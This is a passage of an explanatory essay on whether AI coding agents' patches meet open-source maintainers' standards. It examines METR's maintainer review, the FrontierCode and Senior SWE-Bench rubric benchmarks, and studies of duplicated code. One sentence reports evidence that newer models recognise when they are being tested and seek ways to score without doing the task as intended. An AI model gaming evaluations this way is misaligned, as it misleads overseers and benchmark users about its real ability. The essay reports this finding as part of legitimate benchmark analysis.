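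Other choices helped the agents. Many projects require tests, but METR asked maintainers to ignore missing ones because nobody had told the agents to write proper tests. It also removed debugging files the agents had left behind. In ordinary review, a maintainer could have sent a patch back for either fault.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. This could be unfair to agents because, as OpenAI found in its audits, tests taken from pull requests are sometimes too strict. But when maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). If they accepted 3.7% of all failing patches, the average adjusted acceptance rate would rise by only about two points. This is a rough check because the 31 patches were not a random sample.

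Maintainers saw several solutions to the same issue, which might have made them stricter or more lenient as they went on. METR tested for this and found no sign of it.

The study is therefore good evidence that agents in 2024 and 2025 often produced patches that passed the tests but needed more work before a careful maintainer would merge them. It is much weaker evidence that the agents were worse than an average engineer, because the human patches were finished work from contributors to well-known projects.

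### The dispute over whether acceptance was improving

METR fitted straight lines through the five models' results and found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best available when they came out. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

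Acceptance is still improving, though more slowly than test scores. Without the adjustment, METR gives the difference as 15.5 points a year. Combined with the adjusted difference, this implies that METR's fitted line for adjusted acceptance rises by about 18 points a year, compared with 28 for test scores.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* disputes that acceptance was rising. The post compares three descriptions of the acceptance rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. It tests each description by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the description to the others, and predicting the missing result. The constant predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line. From this, the post concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

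That conclusion is much too strong for five data points. The square roots of the scores give typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the best and worst descriptions differ by less than 1.5 points. With so little data, a constant can fit best because it has fewer parameters to estimate. The constant also fits better than the step, so the same reasoning would rule out an improvement in late 2024, which the post suggests may have happened.

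The choice of models matters more. Readers of the post pointed out that the data mix two companies and models of different sizes. Three of the five models are versions of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet, one is its larger Opus, and only GPT-5 is from OpenAI. GPT-5 came out late in the period and did badly on code quality, so it lowers the end of the line, but this doesn't show that either company's models had stopped improving.

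METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model succeeds at half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
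| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Under maintainer review, the time horizons of the three Sonnet models rise from 2 to 6 to 8 minutes, while those across the full list of models go up and down. Even for Sonnet, most of the improvement came with Claude 3.7 in early 2025, so the post is right that progress on this measure was modest for the rest of that year. METR warns that the horizons are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time. It considers only the large difference between the last two columns a firm result.

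### Evidence on 2026 models

The study's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. METR's *Notes*, its list of short research updates, lists no repeat of the review with newer models through 16 November 2026. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argued that even a tenfold gap would not last long because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, going from an 8-minute horizon to a 50-minute one would take about 8 to 16 months. This estimate assumes that agents' ability to write changes maintainers accept improves as fast as their other abilities, which the 2025 data leave uncertain.

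*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), a newer blind experiment, doesn't settle the question because it includes no human code. Researchers showed participants two working patches side by side and asked which they preferred. They then told participants that a person had written one patch and a language model the other. In fact, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches, because the aim was to measure prejudice. These models are also as old as METR's.

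Automated measurements suggest that verbosity, a common complaint, is less of a problem with some of the newest models. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compares agents' patches with developers' patches for the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 changed 18% fewer lines of code than the developers and GPT-6 Astra changed 15% fewer, but Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 32% more. A short patch can still be a poor one. The library agent's duplicate function has only two lines, but a maintainer would reject it for ignoring `normalize_card`. FrontierCode, a benchmark built on maintainers' standards, gives more direct evidence about such faults, though it doesn't repeat METR's blind comparison with human patches.

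Some maintainers have noticed a large improvement in the AI contributions to their projects. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, now involve AI. Early AI fixes tended to patch symptoms and were not worth merging, but over the past year most have come close to the right solution. This is one maintainer's impression, formed without blind review or a count of accepted changes. Contributors may also have become better at using agents and at choosing which results to submit, so the improvement can't all be credited to the models.

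## Benchmarks that grade design, scope and fit with the codebase

The closest substitute for a blind review of 2026 models is a benchmark that grades agents against criteria maintainers wrote in advance. The most ambitious is Cognition's FrontierCode. Claude Opus 5.5 leads its October 2026 version, the newest, with 45.5%. Opus 5.5 also leads Senior SWE-Bench, where it wrote a correct and tasteful solution in 39.3% of runs. Scores on both benchmarks rose during 2026, but neither has a published score for ordinary engineers.

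### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition built FrontierCode partly because METR had found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The first version has 150 tasks from 36 projects. The agent gets the project's rules on tests, formatting and style, and a task description about a third as long as one in SWE-Bench Pro.

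The maintainer also writes a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the agent's change. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, are non-blockers, which affect the score but wouldn't prevent a merge.

FrontierCode checks these criteria in several ways:

- Hidden tests check the new behaviour. If good solutions could use different function names, a language model first adapts the tests to the agent's code. This avoids the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.
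- Commands run the project's own build, style checks and existing tests.
- The grader runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail.
- Scope limits set which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also check that a change stays inside one function.
- A language model reads the change and judges its style, design and readability.

The agent's tests must fail on the old code because a test that passes both before and after the fix can't detect the bug. This is only a minimum standard, since a test can fail on the old code without checking anything useful. In the library's codebase, a test that calls `clean_card_number` would crash on the old code because that function doesn't exist there.

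A member of the FrontierCode team estimated on Hacker News that a language model judges about 60% of the benchmark's grading criteria. There are roughly 3,000 criteria, or about 20 per task.

To find weak rubrics, the author of each FrontierCode task writes a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and tries to get a passing score with it. The author also writes a good solution that differs from the reference one, to check that the rubric accepts it, and four solutions of varying quality, to check that their scores are properly spread out. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misgrades solutions 81% less often than leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same post they use the 81% figure only for wrong solutions that pass.

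### A rubric for the library's login fix

The scoring rule is easiest to see with an example. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a change in version 2.0 that passes every blocker scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the non-blockers. Suppose the library's maintainer writes this rubric for the login bug:

| Criterion | How the grader checks it | Type | Points |
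|---|---|---|---|
| Members can log in with "2041 7788" | hidden test | blocker | |
| Guest cards still work | existing tests | blocker | |
| The agent's new test fails on the old code | run on the old code | blocker | |
| Only `login.py` and its tests change | list of allowed files | blocker | 70 for passing all four |
| The login page calls `normalize_card` | language model | non-blocker | 15 |
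| The new test is laid out like the others | language model | non-blocker | 10 |
| Names follow the project's conventions | language model | non-blocker | 5 |

The agent's final patch passes all four blockers but adds its own `clean_card_number` function instead of calling `normalize_card`. If it meets the other two criteria, it scores 70 + 0 + 10 + 5 = 85. The agent's digits-only first edit scores zero because it breaks guest cards.

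FrontierCode 1.0 ran each model five times on every task and averaged the results. Suppose three of the agent's attempts duplicate the function and score 85, one calls `normalize_card` and scores 100, and one breaks guest cards and scores zero. The average is (3 × 85 + 100 + 0) / 5 = 71, although 80% of the attempts passed.

If the maintainer decided that the call to `normalize_card` should be a blocker, the three attempts that scored 85 would score zero, and the average would fall from 71 to 20 with no change to the code. A FrontierCode score therefore depends heavily on which faults maintainers treat as blockers.

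### A warning message with a hidden assumption

Lu and colleagues give a real example from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error, the output channel that programs use for error messages. It then has to use this function everywhere the program prints a warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 kept handling them in a way the maintainer would reject. With shorter messages, the difference looks like this:

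```cpp
// The style the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Only use it on old files.\n";

// The style Claude Opus 4.8 used
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Only use it on old files.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `std::cerr` also writes to standard error, so no test of current behaviour could distinguish them. But Opus 4.8's version assumes that `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to standard error. If an engineer later changes the function to write to a log file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still go to standard error. The library's two card functions have the same weakness.

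The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scored zero. The criticism is sound, and the task did ask for the new function to cover every warning. But a zero, which FrontierCode also gives to patches that don't work at all, seems harsh as a measure of how useful this patch was. In ordinary review, a maintainer could point out the problem in one comment, and the agent or an engineer could probably fix it in minutes.

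### The first results, in June 2026

FrontierCode 1.0 had three sets of tasks. Extended contained all 150, Main the 100 hardest and Diamond the 50 hardest. Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The best open-source model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on Diamond but 37% on Extended.

The nesting makes it possible to estimate how Opus 4.8 did on the easier tasks. For the 50 tasks that are in Main but not in Diamond, its average was about:

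(100 × 34.3 − 50 × 13.4) / 50 = 55.2%

For the 50 easiest tasks, it was about:

(150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50 = 86.8%

These figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model at the reasoning effort (how long it thinks) that scored best, and that setting may differ between sets of tasks. Even so, Opus 4.8 met nearly all the maintainers' criteria on a third of the tasks and failed most attempts on another third. The 13.4% score covers only the hardest tasks, and if Cognition chose those based on how models performed, a low score was partly inevitable.

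Solutions in FrontierCode 1.0 were shorter than those in DeepSWE, a benchmark graded by tests, but the tasks were harder for agents, so patch size doesn't explain the difficulty.

### Thoroughness and unstated demands

Version 2.0, released on 27 October 2026, puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. Thoroughness criteria are requirements that the prompt doesn't mention but that the agent should be able to work out from the request and the codebase. For example, if the prompt describes a bug that also exists in similar code elsewhere, the agent should find and fix it in both places.

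In the library's codebase, the password reset page might look up card numbers the same way the login page does. The librarian's issue mentions only the login page because that is the page members complained about. An agent that fixes only `login.py` has done what the issue asked, but members who type a space still can't reset their passwords. A good engineer would probably search for other places that look up card numbers before submitting the fix.

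Other unstated demands concern the quality of the code. Cognition's examples are reusing existing abstractions (functions and structures the project already has), following the project's conventions, and writing tests that would catch real bugs. Calling `normalize_card` is one such demand. It also makes it easier to be thorough, because an engineer who looks for every use of that function will soon notice the pages that don't use it.

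Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python package for analysing networks. The prompt names the new package, lists the features it can leave out, describes the hidden checks and requires code at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. The engineering may be very hard, but the agent doesn't have to guess the requirements.

Thoroughness can conflict with FrontierCode's limits on scope. An agent that fixes the password page and one that tidies up unrelated code in the same file have both gone beyond the issue, but the maintainer would welcome the first change and reject the second. Whether an extra change is thorough or excessive depends on the purpose of the request, and engineers who know a project well have an advantage in judging this.

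### Why scores from different versions can't be compared

The table shows eight models that Cognition tested on both the Main set of version 1.1 and version 2.0, each at its best reasoning effort.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main, % | FrontierCode 2.0, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
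| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Every model scored 9 to 27 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1 because its tasks are harder. The tasks come from 55% more projects and include more security and performance work. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the codebases are 25% larger.

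It also has 43% more blockers, which lowers scores even if agents write equally good code. As with the business rules in Real-SWE, small chances of failure add up. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each blocker would pass all seven blockers in a task 70% of the time, but all ten only 60% of the time.

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 also differ. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 allows ordinary internet use but gives a score of zero to runs that unfairly consult sources containing the solution. Opus 4.8's 34.3% in June and Opus 5.5's 45.5% in October therefore come from different versions of the test, and the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of progress.

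Scores on FrontierCode 1.1 suggest that newer models usually do better than their predecessors, but not always. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%, and Opus 5.5 later scored 54.6%. Grok 4.7 did no better than Grok 4.6, which scored 48.0%. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists 18 models with scores from 31.8% to 54.6%. Opus 5.5 got its top score at medium reasoning effort, so longer thinking apparently didn't help it meet maintainers' standards.

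With 100 tasks, gaps of one or two points between models mean little. The same worst-case calculation as for Real-SWE gives a standard error of 5 points for a score near 50%. Comparisons between models are probably less uncertain than this suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks.

How much a new model improves depends at least as much on the particular benchmark as on whether the benchmark grades quality. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.8 points on FrontierCode, which grades quality. On two benchmarks that grade with tests, its lead was 20.6 points (Terminal-Bench 4.0) and 1.4 points (DeepSWE). These results therefore don't show that quality improves more slowly than the ability to pass tests.

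These results don't cover the newest models. Cognition published its version 2.0 scores before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

### Senior SWE-Bench and its tasteful solve rate

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, most of them taken from pull requests by engineers who had made at least 100 commits (recorded changes) to the project. It reports two measures. The basic solve rate is the share of an agent's runs that produce correct behaviour. The tasteful solve rate counts only the runs that also pass four quality checks: a rubric for the task, a check for bloat, a check that the change fits the codebase, and a comparison with an expert's solution.

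The instructions read like a message from a colleague. In one 549-character example, someone complains that a database backlog keeps growing until a person restarts the system. The message describes what usually happens just before the problem starts but doesn't name a file or function, so the agent has to investigate the running system to find the cause. For comparison, Snorkel AI shows a typical SWE-Bench Pro prompt, which has 5,888 characters and specifies each function's inputs and outputs.

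The benchmark averages taste scores from two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A change passes if it scores more than two out of five, which is a fairly low threshold. Snorkel AI says it calibrated the models against human reviewers.

The table lists four successive models from each of two companies. The last column shows the share of correct solutions that also passed the quality checks, calculated as the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

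| Model | Basic solve rate, % | Tasteful solve rate, % | Correct solutions that were also tasteful, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8 | 18.1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 30.5 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8 | 39.3 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 16.8 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 34.7 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 36.8 | 61 |

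The tasteful rate more than doubled in both series. Quality improved most in the early steps, when the share of correct solutions that were also tasteful rose from about 40% to between 56% and 69%. That share has fluctuated since then, and much of the further improvement has come from solving more tasks correctly. Correctness is still the larger problem. Opus 5.5 failed the basic checks on 38.2% of its runs and only the quality checks on another 22.5%.

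The difference between the two leaders is too small to matter. Opus 5.5's percentages are consistent with 35 tasteful solutions in 89 graded runs, and GPT-6 Astra's with 35 in 95, so both may have produced the same number of tasteful solutions. But the rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 is too large to be chance.

As with FrontierCode, scores can be safely compared only within one table. Fable 5 had earlier led with 29.1%, but in Snorkel AI's autumn 2026 listing, *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, it tied for first with three other models at 34.7%. GPT-5.5's score rose from 15.9% to 29.5%. The models are the same, so the testing or grading must have changed.

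The judges are models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which could bias the results towards those companies. Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 passed the quality checks on 49% to 55% of their correct solutions, somewhat less often than the two companies' leading models. The three models' code may be worse, or the judges may score familiar styles higher. Adding judges from other companies would help to settle this.

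Snorkel AI also lists a solve rate for each of the 50 public tasks. The rates average about 5% for the 20 bugs and 12% for the 24 new features. The highest are 89% for speeding up database queries in a document manager and 78% for the only migration. The overall average of about 11% is far below the leading models' results, so the figures probably come from earlier or weaker agents. They still suggest that a vaguely described bug can be harder for an agent than a new feature, perhaps because the agent has to find the cause before it can change anything.

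### Designing software for other agents to use

In both benchmarks, agents mostly fit their work into an existing design, whereas in LibraryDesignBench, which Snorkel AI also lists, they design software libraries, which are packages of code that other programs call. The benchmark measures how well other agents can use those libraries. Design matters here because a library with confusing functions can work correctly and still cause mistakes in the programs that depend on it.

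Opus 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 47.5%. Changing the harness made little difference for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 45.1% in one and 44.1% in another.

Testing a design by having someone use it is less subjective than asking a judge for an opinion, but agents and people may need different things from a library. An agent can read long documentation in seconds and may have no trouble with an awkward name that would annoy an engineer every day. The agent using the library could also cause a failure, so 48.9% doesn't mean about half of Opus 5.5's designs were bad. The ranking includes only models, so it can't show whether an average engineer's library would do better.

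### What the scores say about engineers

Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's results because it sells Devin and trains its own coding models. When it announced SWE-2, it advertised that the model came within one point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at 64% lower cost. A company that writes a benchmark's rubrics could also train its models on them, which could raise the models' scores without improving their work elsewhere.

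The results from version 2.0 are mildly reassuring on this point. Cognition published them even though SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models in its comparison. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, so the difference between their scores reflects the effect of that training. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0. If the training had mainly taught SWE-2 to exploit version 1.1, its advantage should have shrunk on the new tasks.

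Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models can't learn them in training, but the tasks come from public projects, so a model may still have seen the original fixes. Privacy also means that few people outside Cognition can examine the tasks for flaws, which is how OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now runs FrontierCode 2.0 itself, with a different language model as judge. This checks Cognition's runs, but it uses the same rubrics, so an unfair criterion would affect both sets of results. Half of Senior SWE-Bench's tasks are public, which makes it easier to audit.

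Public tasks also carry a risk of inflated scores. The summary of an earlier talk, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, mentions growing evidence that newer models recognise when they are being tested and look for ways to score without doing the task as intended.

A FrontierCode score is also lower than the share of changes that pass. Under version 2.0's rule, every passing change scores between 70% and 100%, so Opus 5.5's average of 45.5% means that between 45.5% and 65% of its attempts passed all the blockers (45.5 / 0.7 = 65). That share isn't a real merge rate either, because no maintainer reviewed those changes and the agent couldn't respond to comments.

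FrontierCode's standard is probably well above ordinary practice. One maintainer who worked on it said that it "grades like a tech lead", and in many companies a tech lead doesn't examine every change. The rubric might even give zero to some changes that experienced engineers wrote and approved. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted. Some differ because Cognition's checks found edge cases that the original had missed, and in one case an agent found a security hole in the original.

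An average engineer could therefore score well below 100% on these rubrics, and might score below Opus 5.5, particularly with only one attempt in an unfamiliar codebase. But the engineer might also do much better by noticing the unstated demands that agents miss. Cognition's researchers already solve a random selection of the tasks to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Scoring their solutions, and then those of a wider group of working engineers, would provide the missing comparison between agents and engineers.

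## Duplicated and reused code in public repositories

Evidence from public code is mixed on whether agents duplicate more code than people do. In one popular Python project, agents' pull requests scored nearly twice as high as people's on a measure of redundancy, and copied blocks of code have become more common in software overall since 2023. However, comparisons with similar human code or similar projects show no clear rise in copying, and one found only about half as much in the AI-written code. The tools used probably explain part of the difference, because most look for copied text and would miss a function that reimplements an existing one in different code.

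### How a duplicate causes a bug

When the library began printing a slash on its cards, an engineer updated `normalize_card` but not its duplicate, and new members couldn't log in. A missed copy like this costs money because somebody has to notice, trace and fix the second failure separately.

*Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2009) measured how often this happens in five programs in regular use, four at German insurance companies and one an open-source tool. The researchers used software to find groups of code passages, usually at least ten statements long, that matched apart from names and a few edits. The programs' developers then looked at the groups whose copies differed and said whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault.

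The search found 1,427 groups of clones, and in 724 of them the copies differed. The developers judged 203 of these differences to be accidental and about half of those (107) to be faults, so 7.5% of all the groups contained a fault. In one case, someone had added a check for a missing value to one copy but not to the other, which could still crash. Seventeen of the faults could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused behaviour that users could notice, and 46 were less visible, such as small memory leaks. Juergens and colleagues counted unclear cases as intentional, so the true counts may be higher.

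The harm seems to depend on whether engineers know about the copies. In the one program written in Cobol, an old business language, only about 10% of the differences between copies were accidental, compared with 29% to 37% in the other four programs. Its maintainers said that copying is so common in Cobol that they routinely search for duplicates when they change code. Searching works well for pasted code, but a search for the text of `normalize_card` won't find a separately written function that does the same job, such as `clean_card_number`.

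Studies disagree on whether clones are harmful. Juergens and colleagues list several earlier studies that found no clear link between cloning and how hard code is to change. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) also describes the evidence as contradictory, but its own study of three Java programs found faults in 17% of inexact clones, close to the 15% (107 of 724) that Juergens and colleagues found. These studies cover code that people wrote and maintained, so they don't show whether duplicates also hinder agents that later work on the code.

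### The Max Redundancy Score

Huang and colleagues tried to measure rewritten code as well as copied code. They examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents. It has more pull requests in the AIDev dataset than any other project. The agents' changes were written with models available before August 2025.

The method relies on embeddings. A model called CodeSage-Large turns each function into a long list of numbers, and functions that do similar things should get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, giving 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The Max Redundancy Score (MRS) of a pull request *P* is:

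MRS(P) = max over new functions f of [ max over existing functions g of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

where v(f) is the embedding of function f, and cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A separate tool, PyRef, first excludes functions that the change only moved or renamed. The method then finds each remaining new function's closest match in the codebase as it was before the change, and keeps only the highest of these similarities.

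Suppose the library's agent submits a pull request with three new functions, and the codebase already has three others. The table shows made-up similarities between them.

| New function | `normalize_card` | `send_overdue_notice` | `count_loans` | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `clean_card_number` | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| `send_login_alert` | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| `count_failed_logins` | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

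The pull request's score is max(0.84, 0.61, 0.47) = 0.84. If the agent had called `normalize_card` instead of writing `clean_card_number`, the score would have been 0.61. Huang and colleagues used the maximum rather than the average because a single badly duplicated function can cause trouble later, even if the rest of the change is original.

Agents' pull requests scored 0.2867 on average, 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people's, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The two groups looked similar at low scores. Most of the gap came from agents having more pull requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

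### What else could explain the gap

Both averages are surprisingly low. Each score comes from the closest match among all the functions in a large project, and most new functions have something in common with an existing one. An average of 0.15 suggests that many pull requests scored zero, probably because they added no functions and only did something like correct the documentation or fix one line inside an existing function. The paper doesn't explain how it scores such changes.

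If pull requests that add no functions score zero, agents could have a higher average than people even if their functions are no more redundant. Suppose pull requests that add functions average 0.6 in both groups. Agents would then average 0.2867 if about 48% of their pull requests added a function, and people would average 0.1532 if about 26% of theirs did.

Such a difference is plausible because Huang and colleagues didn't match the tasks that agents and people worked on. Routine upkeep rarely needs a new function, and in the first AIDev paper it made up a much larger share of people's pull requests than of those from Codex, Devin or Copilot.

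However, in the same paper's wider sample of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, 85.5% of people's file changes and 84.7% of agents' had a complexity score of zero. Adding a function would usually raise this score, so the two groups may have added functions about equally often. But these figures count files, not pull requests, and crewAI could differ from other projects.

Pull requests that add more functions are also more likely to get a high score. If each new function has a 10% chance of closely resembling an existing one, a pull request with one new function has a 10% chance of a high score, and one with three has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). So if agents add more functions per pull request than people do, their scores will be higher even if each function is just as original as a person's.

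Two functions can also have a high similarity without being duplicates. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jdaviz, a program for viewing astronomical data. Two of its functions had a similarity of 0.8, measured with different embedding models from Huang's. One reports whether the user has selected only image viewers, and the other selects all the image viewers. They share a short check that could usefully be moved into its own function, but neither function could replace the other.

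The crewAI result therefore suggests that agents duplicate more code, but it isn't strong evidence. Huang and colleagues could test this with their existing data by excluding pull requests that add no functions, then comparing agent and human pull requests that add the same number. crewAI's developers could then check the highest-scoring functions to see how many are real duplicates.

### Reviewers' reactions to agents' pull requests

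Huang and colleagues also looked at whether reviewers objected to agents' work. They used a language model to sort comments on pull requests in the wider sample into six emotions and a neutral category, excluding comments by bots. Most comments were neutral for both agents' and people's pull requests. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise.

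The paper concludes that reviewers watch less closely for duplication when code looks plausible and passes its tests. That may be true, but the emotions reviewers express are weak evidence for it. A reviewer can ask for a duplicate function to be removed in a neutral tone, and has little reason to get angry with a program. The emotion model was also trained on everyday English, so it may misread technical discussion.

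A better test would compare reviewers' comments on pull requests with high and low redundancy scores. If reviewers mentioned duplication no more often when the scores were high, that would be stronger evidence that they overlook it.

### GitClear's figures for 2023 to 2026

GitClear, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, has far more data. Its 2026 analysis with the software company GitKraken covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to mid-2026. The table combines figures and definitions from LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) and flamehaven's *AI-Assisted Coding* (2026).

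| Measure | What it tracks | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks | five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
| Moved code | lines relocated instead of newly written or deleted | −70% |
| Functional connectivity | how often new code calls other functions | −35% |
| Legacy refactoring | changes to code that nobody had touched for a year | −74% |
| Error masking | code that suppresses errors without dealing with the cause | +47% |

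GitClear treats moved code as a sign of reuse. For example, if an engineer moved `normalize_card` into a common file so that the library's login and registration pages could share it, its lines would count as moved. Functional connectivity is closer to the usual meaning of reuse because it tracks calls to functions.

The duplication measure compares lines of text, so it finds pasted code but misses most rewritten code. It wouldn't count `clean_card_number`, which is only two lines long and shares almost no text with `normalize_card`. If agents mainly rewrite existing functions instead of pasting them, GitClear's 81% figure leaves out much of the duplication they cause.

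The trend also can't show how much of the rise is due to agents because, as flamehaven points out, the repositories, the developers and their ways of working may all have changed over the same years. GitClear classes about a quarter of all commits as AI-assisted. If these commits moved no code, everyone else moved as much as in 2023, and all commits were the same size, moved code would have fallen by about 25%, but it fell by 70%. So either AI-assisted commits are much larger than others, or GitClear misses a lot of AI use, or people working without AI also move less code than before.

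The rise in duplication is easier to attribute to AI because the difference it would require between AI-assisted and other commits is large but not impossible. If duplication in other commits had stayed at the 2023 level, AI-assisted commits would need about 4.2 times that level to produce an 81% rise overall (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81).

Timing is another reason for doubt. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in the company's previous analysis, which covered changes up to December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code. Autocomplete and chat assistants may have contributed to that early decline, but today's agents can't have caused it. GitClear also couldn't always tell which changes involved AI. *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) took each year's level of AI adoption from surveys of developers.

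GitClear's numbers also vary a lot between editions. LeadDev reported that the previous edition found an eightfold rise in duplicated blocks during 2024 alone. The new edition reports an 81% increase over more than three years, even though duplication was still rising, so GitClear must have changed its measure or its sample.

GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings. Its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* offers to produce the same data for readers' own teams, and managers who worry about AI code have more reason to buy it. But GitClear also publishes favorable findings. Its *Atlas* reports that heavy AI users write 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users, though it cautions that this partly reflects who uses AI most. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev he was encouraged that duplication hadn't risen as much in the latest data.

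### Comparisons with matched human code and projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI code with human code from the same projects. They searched GitHub for comments that credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and worked out which function or file each comment described. They then tried to match each piece of AI code with up to two human pieces of similar length, in the same language and from a nearby folder, written before the project's first known use of AI. They found matches for 7,471 files and 36,855 smaller pieces of code, mostly functions.

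In the human code, 27.57% of lines were duplicated, about twice the 14.29% in the AI code. Nearly all of the difference came from code repeated across files (26.62% against 13.22%). AI files averaged slightly more clones each (0.504 against 0.448), so their clones were probably shorter.

This result and Huang's could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Mao and colleagues used jscpd, which detects copied and pasted code but would miss most semantic clones. People may paste more code while AI tools rewrite more of it, as Huang and colleagues suspected. Testing this would require applying both kinds of measurement to the same changes.

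Mao's result may not apply to coding agents, because ChatGPT wrote most of the AI code. A person who asks a chatbot for one function may know the codebase well enough to avoid duplicating existing code, but an agent that writes a whole pull request has to find existing functions itself. People who credit an AI tool in a comment may also be more careful than those who don't, so the result may not apply to uncredited AI code either.

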